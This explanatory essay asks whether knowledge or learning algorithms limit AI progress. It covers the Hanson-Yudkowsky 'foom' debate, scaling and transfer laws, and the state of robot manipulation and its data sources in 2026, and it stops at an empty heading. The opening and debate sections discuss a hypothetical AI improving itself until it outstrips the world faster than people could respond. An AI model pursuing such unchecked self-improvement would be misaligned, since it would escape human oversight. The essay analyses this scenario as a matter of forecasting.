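# Robotics and other data-scarce domains as tests of whether knowledge bottlenecks capability

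## What is the dispute over knowledge and algorithms?

Artificial intelligence has advanced unevenly. By 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems and were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, yet robots still handled everyday objects far less well than people do, language models were weaker in languages with little digital text, and parts of experimental science had changed much less than mathematics. One of the two main explanations is a knowledge bottleneck, meaning that capability in a field depends mainly on how much relevant knowledge or data a system has absorbed. There is a great deal of written mathematics and code, but there are few recordings of people handling objects. The other explanation is an algorithm bottleneck, meaning that capability depends mainly on how well a system learns and reasons from what it has. If so, a better learner could manage with the existing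 recordings. Hardware and other practical obstacles may also account for part of the lag.

Whether knowledge is the bottleneck affects how soon an AI that becomes extremely capable in one field will become capable in others. Suppose an AI surpasses every human mathematician. If knowledge is the bottleneck, it still has to gather experience of surgery, plumbing and chemistry field by field, only as fast as the physical work in each allows. If its success in mathematics came instead from a compact core, a small set of general methods of thought that would yield competence in most fields at once, it should become strong in the other fields soon after, and people would have much less time to notice and respond.

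### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local takeoff, in which one AI project improves its own system until it outstrips the rest of the world, within weeks or perhaps a couple of years.

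Hanson thought the disagreement was about two parts of a mind, its content and its architecture. He defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular ones. A fact about Paris or a trick for catching a ball would be content, since a builder can add it without changing much else. The overall scheme by which a system learns and combines such pieces would be architecture. Hanson held that minds are powerful because they contain an enormous amount of good content, which evolution and then culture accumulated over a very long time. At Jane Street he compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value lies in the many people already doing specific things in it.

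Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outpacing everyone else. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed this, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

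Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "about being able to learn lots of things". He thought this ability came mostly from architecture, and that architecture consisted mostly of a few deep insights. One of his examples of such an insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that lets a program work out how evidence about one thing should change its beliefs about another. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights of that size, and later the same evening he suggested that one or two might be enough for a system to pull ahead. He thought even a good learner would need data, but he wrote that a well-designed mind would need less sensory data and less computation than a human does. A small group of programmer-teachers, followed later by a large pool of electronic data, would supply enough.

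That makes the dispute one of quantity. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this was far too little, since he guessed that turning an unimportant program into one that could take over the world would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of improvement. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive part was smaller, perhaps two to six orders of magnitude between the point where an AI can sustain its own improvement and the point where it has molecular nanotechnology, with more growth afterwards. A million is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty doublings would cover even the top of Yudkowsky's range, though neither man had a way to measure how much improvement was needed.

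Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing when they discussed babies. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was such a case. Hanson replied that a baby's genes encode what sorts of pattern to expect, that parents steer a child's attention towards useful things, and that people tell children a great deal. Yudkowsky said that he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. Hanson was also willing to build in some general rules of reasoning, but he did not expect them to take a system far until it had inherited large parts of what humanity has learned.

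Yudkowsky argued from biology that a mind needs little built in at the start. The human genome is about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90 per cent of it to be junk, which leaves at most about 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. This limits what a newborn can know, but not what the child learns over the next twenty years, and Hanson's case rests heavily on that learning.

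Hanson objected to the idea of a compact core by arguing that some systems are just a mass of details, which one masters only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky asked him to separate whether compact insights into intelligence exist from whether anybody is likely to find them in a reasonable time. Even if somebody finds them, a system equipped with them might still need a good deal of experience in each new field. Hanson has continued to emphasise details. In an interview that AI Impacts later summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general, because most of the value in any collection of tools lies in the specific ones.

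### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, by his figure, and their lines separated only some five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build complex new machinery in the brain. Brain scans show almost the same regions in both species, with some of them larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees do no science and take no part in the economy. He concluded that a small change in a mind's design can make a vast difference to what it can do. Chimpanzees also have knowledge that people lack, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they still don't outperform people in any science.

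In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary written after the live debate, Hanson (2011) granted that something important had happened to human brains, but argued that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees also have culture, but too little of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He added that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support to pass a threshold, after which it keeps growing. A modest change in the brain could therefore have an enormous effect once, by carrying a species over that threshold, without implying that a long series of equally powerful changes remains for AI researchers to find.

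If culture explained the difference between human and ape abilities, an ape raised among people should benefit from it. Yudkowsky raised the case of Kanzi, an ape who as an infant picked up human skills that researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi learned remarkably well but did not go on to do science. Hanson answered that people have managed to domesticate only a small fraction of animal species, and that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders. That seems a fair explanation of why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs, but a poor one of why none has ever contributed a theory. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point, because human and ape brains do differ and access to culture does not make up for the difference.

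Hanson's stronger argument was about the size of the human transition. In a post from the original debate, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008), he compared the arrival of humans with the arrival of farming and of industry, judging each by how much it raised the growth rate of population and resource use. The three jumps looked similar in size. Farming and industry required no new brain design, so if brain design were the dominant force in history, the first jump should be clearly larger than the other two. Hanson admitted that he did not know enough about the first humans to discuss them in detail, and growth rates are only one possible measure. Still, the comparison counts against the view that the human brain was a far bigger change than anything that followed.

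Other writers have since questioned how much the comparison can teach us about AI. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, called the gap between humans and chimpanzees a zero-to-one difference. Humans have symbolic language and cumulative technology, chimpanzees essentially have neither, and a species can make that step only once. If so, a language model trained on much of what people have written has already made it. The essay *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* questions whether differences between living species show how their ancestors differed. Human children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but they may have evolved that capacity because culture was already useful. Similarly, the harmlessness of chihuahuas is not evidence that they descend from unusually harmless wolves. Hanson himself, in the interview with AI Impacts, interpreted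 the research on human origins as pointing to several modest brain improvements, with no clear break in architecture.

### How present-day systems learn

The debate took place before today's AI systems existed. Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

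Developers first pretrain a language model on a large general dataset, teaching it to predict the next piece of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as answering medical questions. Transfer occurs when training in one field improves performance in another, for instance when practice on computer code makes a model better at logic puzzles. In-context learning happens without changing the model's parameters. For example, a user puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle into the model's input, and the model picks up the pattern and solves the next one.

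A robot's policy is the trained model that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into motor commands. Engineers have two common ways of training one. In imitation learning, people perform the task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions itself and receives a reward when it succeeds, so it can discover methods that nobody showed it, though usually only after a great many attempts. Both methods have counterparts in language models. Pretraining on human text is a kind of imitation, and reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer immediately and with little computation.

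Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one robot learns to fold a towel correctly nine times in ten after 50 demonstrations and another needs 5,000, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient on that task. But if the first robot started from a model that had already processed billions of images, the comparison depends on whether those images count as data. The same question arises for people, who learn to fold a towel in minutes after years of handling cloth.

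### Who turned out to be right?

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, several readers went back to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to judge who had been right. The two men had made few precise predictions, so these readers often disagreed about what each had committed himself to.

The clearest evidence in the dispute favors Yudkowsky and concerns Cyc, a project in which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense facts by hand in a logical notation. Hanson had admired the project. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that lack of content was the main obstacle, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Yudkowsky thought that recording parsed sentences had little to do with intelligence. Today's leading models do not use Cyc's database, and even in 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

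Hanson's best point is that the most general AI systems so far owe their breadth to pretraining on a large share of everything people have written, which looks very much like inheriting humanity's content. Some scorers added in 2023 that these models mostly imitated experts and made little new knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that remark out of date, but the systems behind such results still start from human text. Yudkowsky has pointed to AlphaGo Zero as a case on the other side, because it mastered the board game Go without studying any human games.

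Defenders of Yudkowsky also point out that laboratories generally discard an old model and train its replacement from scratch. If minds grew mainly by accumulating content, one would expect developers to carry the learned content from one system to the next. Yudkowsky stressed in 2008 that AI projects reused little of one another's learned knowledge, and the field still resembles his description in this respect. However, laboratories keep the dataset when they discard the trained network. Retraining therefore shows that a general method can absorb the content again, and that this is often more convenient than moving it between networks, but it does not show that the method could have done without the content.

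Two further developments give each side some support. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on common standards, as cars and aeroplanes did, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. But the transformer is a fairly simple design that handles text, images and speech, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have hoped for. The second development concerns computing power, which is a separate factor from knowledge and algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed during the debate that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as intelligent as a person, whereas Hanson expected successes to come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The following decade largely matched Hanson's expectation, though better training methods have also greatly reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance.

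Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had described the combination that worked. A general learner succeeded by learning from raw text, the sort of approach Hanson had dismissed, but it used far more human content and hardware than Yudkowsky thought necessary.

### Why content and architecture are hard to separate

The debate is hard to score partly because its main terms, "content" and "architecture", overlap. During the live debate, Hanson conceded that he would call most of what is in a powerful mind content while Yudkowsky might call it architecture, and said that architecture made of a million little pieces is more or less content anyway. In their written definitions, Hanson counted as content anything inside a system that helps it focus its attention well, while Yudkowsky counted as architecture the habit of looking for causal structure in the world. That habit is surely one way of focusing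 attention well, so it could count as either.

Knowledge and algorithms are even harder to separate in neural networks. A large language model's billions of parameters hold both facts, such as the date of a battle, and procedures, such as the steps of long division and whatever allows the model to notice that a proof has gone wrong. The model learns both from text through the same training, so an algebra textbook can supply knowledge and also improve how the model reasons. Human education seems to work similarly. A child who learns to read and count gains new ways of thinking as well as new information.

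Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on how people use the word in arguments about AI, proposes distinguishing two levels. The upper level is the learning algorithm that programmers write, which can be short and simple. The lower level is whatever the algorithm finds during training, which can be sprawling and detailed. Both men could then be right about the same machine, Yudkowsky about the upper level and Hanson about the lower. The page leaves open where extra data and computing power belong, since they change neither the programmers' basic idea nor any particular fact. It also quotes a remark that Hanson's argument requires both that a mind need a lot of content and that there be no master trick for learning or producing it.

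Experimenters can make some progress without agreeing on what counts as knowledge and what counts as an algorithm. They can measure sample efficiency, which is how much data from a field a system needs to become competent in it, and transfer, which is how much training in other fields reduces that amount. Both are hard to measure for language models in mathematics or programming, because the pretraining data contain so much of each subject that it is difficult to tell whether a model worked something out or reproduced it from that data.

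## What would each view predict where data is scarce?

Sample efficiency and transfer are easier to measure in fields with little data, because researchers know more exactly what a system has already seen. If knowledge is the bottleneck, skill in such a field should rise predictably as developers add data from it, and skill gained in other fields should do little to reduce the amount needed. A new learning method should also help little unless it comes with new data. If algorithms are the bottleneck, a strong general learner should need only a few examples, and a better method should greatly improve skill with the same data.

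A robot that mastered a wide range of new tasks after ten demonstrations of each would be strong evidence against a knowledge bottleneck. If a decade of new training methods did not change the number of demonstrations needed, that would be evidence against an algorithm bottleneck. Most real results fall between these extremes, so it helps to quantify them.

### How fast does error fall as data grows?

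A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. For data alone, the usual form is:

L(D) = E + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error on examples it did not see in training. A language model has a high loss when it assigns low probability to the words that came next. D is the amount of training data, measured for text in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data the model gets, because the preceding text does not fully determine what a writer will put next. The rest, B/D^β, is the reducible loss. B sets its overall size, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as data grows.

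The best-known constants come from a 2022 study in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, including Chinchilla. They reported E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Their full equation has a similar term for model size, which one can ignore if the model is large enough. With 100 billion tokens, the reducible loss is then about 0.34. To halve it, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. That takes 1.2 trillion tokens, and halving the loss again would take about 14 trillion. If the same exponent held for robots, a laboratory with 1,000 hours of recordings would need about 12,000 hours to halve its policy's reducible loss.

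The factor of 12 is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gave E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37, and with those values halving the reducible loss takes only about 6.7 times the data. The exponent also depends on how E, the irreducible loss, is estimated. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving it out of a similar law for model size changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Hundreds of language-model runs left this much room for error, so an exponent from a handful of robot experiments deserves considerable caution.

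### What would a better algorithm change?

A better learning algorithm could lower B or raise β. Lowering B saves the same proportion of data at every scale. If a new method halves B while β stays at 0.28, developers can reach any given loss with a twelfth of the data they needed before. Raising β saves a larger proportion as the target loss gets lower. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 3,700 times the data when β is 0.28, but only about 500 times when it is 0.37.

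So far, better methods seem mostly to have lowered B. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered translation, language modelling, images and speech, and found that new architectures and training procedures shifted the curve without making it steeper. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found much the same with newer methods. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit computation. Under standard training, the models eventually overfitted, meaning they learned accidental details of the text and got worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues then penalised large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models.

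They estimated that the stronger penalty alone made training 2.29 times as data-efficient, and both changes together 5.17 times. These figures assume an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but the best set of models they trained was still 3.75 times as data-efficient. When they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the exponents for all the methods lay between 0.23 and 0.24, so the saving came from a lower B. A fall of about a third is enough to produce it.

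In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent stays close to one third because of softmax, the step in which a network turns its scores into probabilities, and that changes to the architecture or data mostly affect the coefficients. Both 0.28 and 0.37 are near one third. Kim and colleagues found noticeably lower exponents, though their models were trained on the same text many times, which is not the situation Liu and Gore mainly had in mind.

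*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites an exception from work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building the problem's symmetries into the network did change the data exponent. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces in it, and a network with this fact built in does not have to learn it from examples. One could call that a better algorithm, or a piece of physics that the designers supplied by hand. A steeper curve may also come from the data rather than the algorithm. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that switching to another dataset or adding noise to the inputs strongly affects the exponent.

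### How much is training in another field worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others first on ordinary text and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They named this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

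D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word position. k sets the overall scale, while α and β set how strongly the result depends on D_F and N, respectively. This β is a different quantity from the β in the data scaling law. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

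For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives a D_T of roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off their measured curve for the same case, so the formula is only approximate here. Ten times as much Python would raise D_T by only half, and the ratio would fall to about 72. Relative to the data available, pretraining therefore helps most where data is scarcest. A model ten times larger would raise D_T by a factor of about 2.4.

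This is hard to reconcile with a strict knowledge bottleneck, in which each field has to supply nearly all of its own data. But the transfer need not come from general reasoning, because Python code contains English comments and names, and a large collection of text contains some Python. Hernandez and colleagues tested the effect of stray Python by adding a little more to the pretraining text, and concluded that it explained only a minority of the transfer. They were also surprised by how little other programming languages helped. Making half of the pretraining data non-Python code raised the amount transferred only about tenfold before any fine-tuning, and they concluded that Python was much better training for Python. When Python was plentiful, pretraining made their smallest models worse.

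An earlier study had tested only one target. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model on small samples from five datasets and fitted a law with a term called the transfer gap, which determines how much the model would still depend on data from the new field after unlimited pretraining. If capability comes from a compact core, the gap should be small almost everywhere. But it ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. The biographies' large gap makes sense because reasoning can't reveal made-up facts. The gap for a cat's genome was only 0.55, but Barnett says this is because the sequence contained little that the model could learn. Barnett speculated that the transfer gap largely determines how hard robotics is, but did not measure it for robots.

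*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to more than 400 languages, using 774 training runs. Its scaling law replaces D, the amount of data, with "effective data", which counts a token of another language as some fraction of a token of the target language. Transfer was strongest between languages that share a script or family. Fine-tuning a multilingual model worked better at first, but training from scratch on the target language overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a similar conversion between kinds of medical scan. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), the amount of pretraining data mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning data, though both consisted of images. Transfer clearly occurs, but it seems to depend a good deal on how much the two fields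 have in common.

### What kind of data is missing?

The symbol D represents all data as alike, but a field can be short of data in several ways. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay mainly about whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage.

A shortage of quantity means too little of a kind of data that developers already have. In the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3 per cent as many tokens as English. A shortage of quality means that the data shows the right skill, but poorly. A chemistry laboratory might have thousands of records of a reaction, few of which give the temperature accurately. A shortage of coverage means that a skill or fact is missing altogether. Forethought's example is operating factory machines,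 which a robot trained only in kitchens would never have seen.

A more sample-efficient learner would be less limited by the quantity of data, and it might cope better with careless records, as people often do. Gaps in coverage are harder to overcome. A good reasoner may be able to work out what an unfamiliar lever does by trying it, but it can't deduce the Swahili word for "lever" from text in which the word never appears. Experiments that add data also need to distinguish quantity from coverage, since recording for an hour in each of a thousand kitchens adds coverage that another thousand hours in the same kitchen would not.

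### Why does a lag prove so little?

Robots lag and robot data is scarce, but this doesn't show that knowledge is the bottleneck, because a weak learner needs a lot of data and would also do worst where data is scarce. In the scaling law, the reducible loss is high if D, the amount of data, is small or if B is large. With β at 0.28, doubling B raises the loss as much as losing eleven twelfths of the data, and nobody can tell the two apart from the loss alone. Forethought similarly says that present-day AI's weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation are probably intertwined, since both appear as poor performance where there is little data. Steady improvement with more data doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because good and bad learners both improve that way.

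One way to separate the explanations is to add data while keeping the method fixed. However, a model that gets more data usually also trains for more steps, and Liu and Gore argue that once a dataset is large and varied enough, the steps matter more than the fresh data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work that gives this some support. In that work, up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but after that the benefit of repetition faded quickly and new data was more useful. A fair comparison would therefore train the models with and without the added data for the same number of steps, and robot experiments need the same control.

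Another option is to change the method while keeping the data fixed, as Kim and colleagues did. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this approach further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during training, taught each new version partly from the one before, and combined the versions' predictions. This was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a plain baseline, although averaging the predictions of separately trained models had already reached about 10 times. Gains like these are what we would expect if algorithms are the bottleneck, and they show that ordinary training leaves much of the value of its data unused. But the method made up to 960 passes over the text, so part of the saving in data came from extra computation, and 100 million tokens is still far more than a few examples.

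Pretraining data also counts in a test of whether knowledge bottlenecks capability. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model already trained on images and text, so engineers who switch to one change the data as well as the method. Forethought suspects that much of the measured progress in language-model algorithms may likewise come from better data.

Another test is to give a person the same data and tools as the AI system. If someone operating a robot remotely, with only its cameras and gripper, can do a job that the robot's policy cannot, the hardware is not the obstacle. New video games allow a similar test of learning. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people and AI systems played the same unfamiliar games. People solved 76 per cent of the levels on average, typically within about 73 steps. The best reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before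 answering, came within ten percentage points of people on most games and needed a similar number of steps. Where systems trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded, they typically needed 10 to 100 times as many steps. Evidently, some learners can do well with little experience of a game. However, the people and the reasoning models both brought earlier knowledge to the games, so the test doesn't show how much of their advantage came from a better way of learning. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a similar test with 21 to 30 students per game, compares AI agents with the best few players, a higher standard than the average player.

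Translating Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, offers a similar test with a fixed set of study materials. In a version described in *Cartridges* (2025), a model has to translate the language using mainly one grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. A person could study the same materials. What the model learned earlier can still affect its translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) describes a sentence in which a model translated the name "Camat" as "District Officer", the word's meaning in Indonesian. A person who knew Indonesian could easily make the same mistake.

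## How far behind is robot manipulation, and how little data has it had?

Robots have become fairly good at moving around but remain much worse at handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks and placed each task at one of five stages. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a remote operator, which means most industrial robots.

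| Stage | What it means | Tasks at this stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
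| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work within a limited area or operation | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially and have proven their economic value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; manoeuvring underwater |

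On this scale, all three navigation tasks had reached real-world use, but only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects had. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference partly to how much error each kind of task allows. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the operator can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles items as delicate as a bag of sweets, operates in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that systems of this kind succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

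Furniture assembly was much further from use. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of wooden plank while a person drove all the screws. No one had tried to have a robot connect the cables inside a PC case, although several robots could plug connectors into ports that were easy to reach. The cooking task, which no one had tried either, required a robot to learn each new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. This is close to the test that would count most strongly against a knowledge bottleneck if a robot passed it.

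Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was transfer to new objects, places and tasks. They considered speed less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind how long the laundry takes while they are out. In most demonstrations, engineers had fine-tuned the robot for one task in one setting. For instance, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door and a lockbox, but nobody had shown it opening other locks. Google DeepMind used 2,000 training demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, with 70 per cent success, and 3,000 for a messier version, with 40 per cent success. Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's robots did both in homes that were not in their training data. Companies rarely publish tests of transfer, so some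 robots may adapt better than the public evidence shows.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 everyday challenges for robots, including turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Holson recalled in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

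Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned an existing policy separately for each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. On average, the resulting policies succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. Two of the hardest challenges were physically impossible for the robot, whose gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

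The policy had already learned from a large amount of robot data before the engineers fine-tuned it on just nine hours more. When they instead fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, it completed none of the tasks and got only 9 per cent of the way on average. The nine hours therefore measure how much data a new task requires after pretraining, not how much the robot needed altogether.

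Holson also doubted that the policies would cope with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and had the impression that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data. Success rates depend a good deal on the test. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88 per cent of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots did much better on tasks for which the company had tuned them.

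### Robots at work in late 2026

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but most of them repeat programmed movements. Humanoid robots, which are supposed to be more flexible, are far rarer. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) gives the example of Agility Robotics, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Agility had three robots at its flagship customer. In the first half of the year, it took in $174,362 and sold no robots.

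Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, of which only the low thousands were working and most of the others were for entertainment. Larger orders depend on trials. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put the robots in warehouses over four years if the tests succeed. Sales are only a rough guide to ability, because price and safety also affect whether warehouse operators buy a robot.

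Physical Intelligence offers better evidence about learning. In October 2026 it began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models with their own data. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck without a driver, and a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. Developers spent four days repeatedly training and testing the second application. The early partners all followed much the same procedure. They recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tried it on the robot and used its failures to decide what to record next. A general policy made new tasks easier to learn, but developers still had to gather data for each one.

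In August 2026 tbreak reported that GEN-1.5, a robot-control model from Generalist AI, succeeded 59 per cent of the time on ten short, simple tasks after one demonstration. General language models do much worse when they have to direct an arm themselves. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), such models completed at most 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks in a simulator when they issued each movement of the gripper.

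### Where does robot data come from?

Text provides training examples for a language model with almost no extra work, because the next word in the text is always the correct answer. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, and that Epoch AI has estimated the stock of good, accessible text at about 300 trillion. Robotics had no comparable stock of training data.

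A training example for a robot usually pairs the camera images and joint positions at one moment with the action that came next, such as a new set of joint angles. The policy learns to predict that action. At ten readings a second, a one-minute recording of a robot folding a towel contains about 600 examples. Neighbouring examples are nearly identical, though, so the policy learns much less from them than it would from 600 different situations.

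The traditional way to record them is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot by remote control. This captures the exact movements of the robot that will use the data, so every recorded action is one it can perform. But it requires both a robot and a person for the whole recording. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), a promotional article about a data supplier, one robot yields only a few hours of data a day, and a company has to record again when it switches robots. At four hours a day, six robots would need a year to record one year of continuous movement.

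Cheaper equipment has helped with data collection. The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* reports that a single research arm used to cost about $30,000, while a mobile kit with four arms, two of them for the operator, now costs only a little more. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents more than a million recorded attempts at 217 tasks.

Handheld grippers let people record manipulation data without a robot. A person picks things up with a gripper like the robot's while a camera and sensors record its path. Generalist AI used wearable pincers, which it calls "data hands", to gather over half a million hours of manipulation data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People can take such devices into homes and workplaces where installing a robot would be awkward. But the recording doesn't include a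 robot arm's movements, so engineers have to calculate which joint movements would carry the gripper along the same path, and some arms can't follow that path.

Video of people working is cheaper still, because the worker needs only a camera. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, describes a startup that pays gig workers to film physical jobs from their own point of view, and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, notes that such video also covers a wide range of human tasks. Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of it. In November 2026 NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours, from a collection of one million, with measurements of the wearer's head and hands. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that video of human hands does not capture touch, the forces at a robot's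 joints or the limits of its motors.

Recording the video costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing it costs 500 to 700 yuan, according to an industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. According to the same article, the EgoScale project pretrained a policy on human video but still used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more training on robot data.

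Researchers don't yet know how well video can replace robot recordings. HumanEgo, a system from the University of Maryland, succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on four tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each. UMIACS, the university's computing institute, reports that this was 41 per cent better than teleoperation recorded over the same length of time. Four tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that recordings of people moving naturally can be more useful than the same amount of clumsy remote control.

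A robot can also learn from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own practice in a method called RECAP. According to The Robot Report, the company doubled the rate at which its robots completed tasks such as fitting an espresso filter and assembling a cardboard box. But the robot must already succeed sometimes, and a person or an automated system must judge each attempt. Practice also makes it harder to tell whether the bottleneck is the data or the learning method, because a better method produces better data.

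### The 100,000-year data gap

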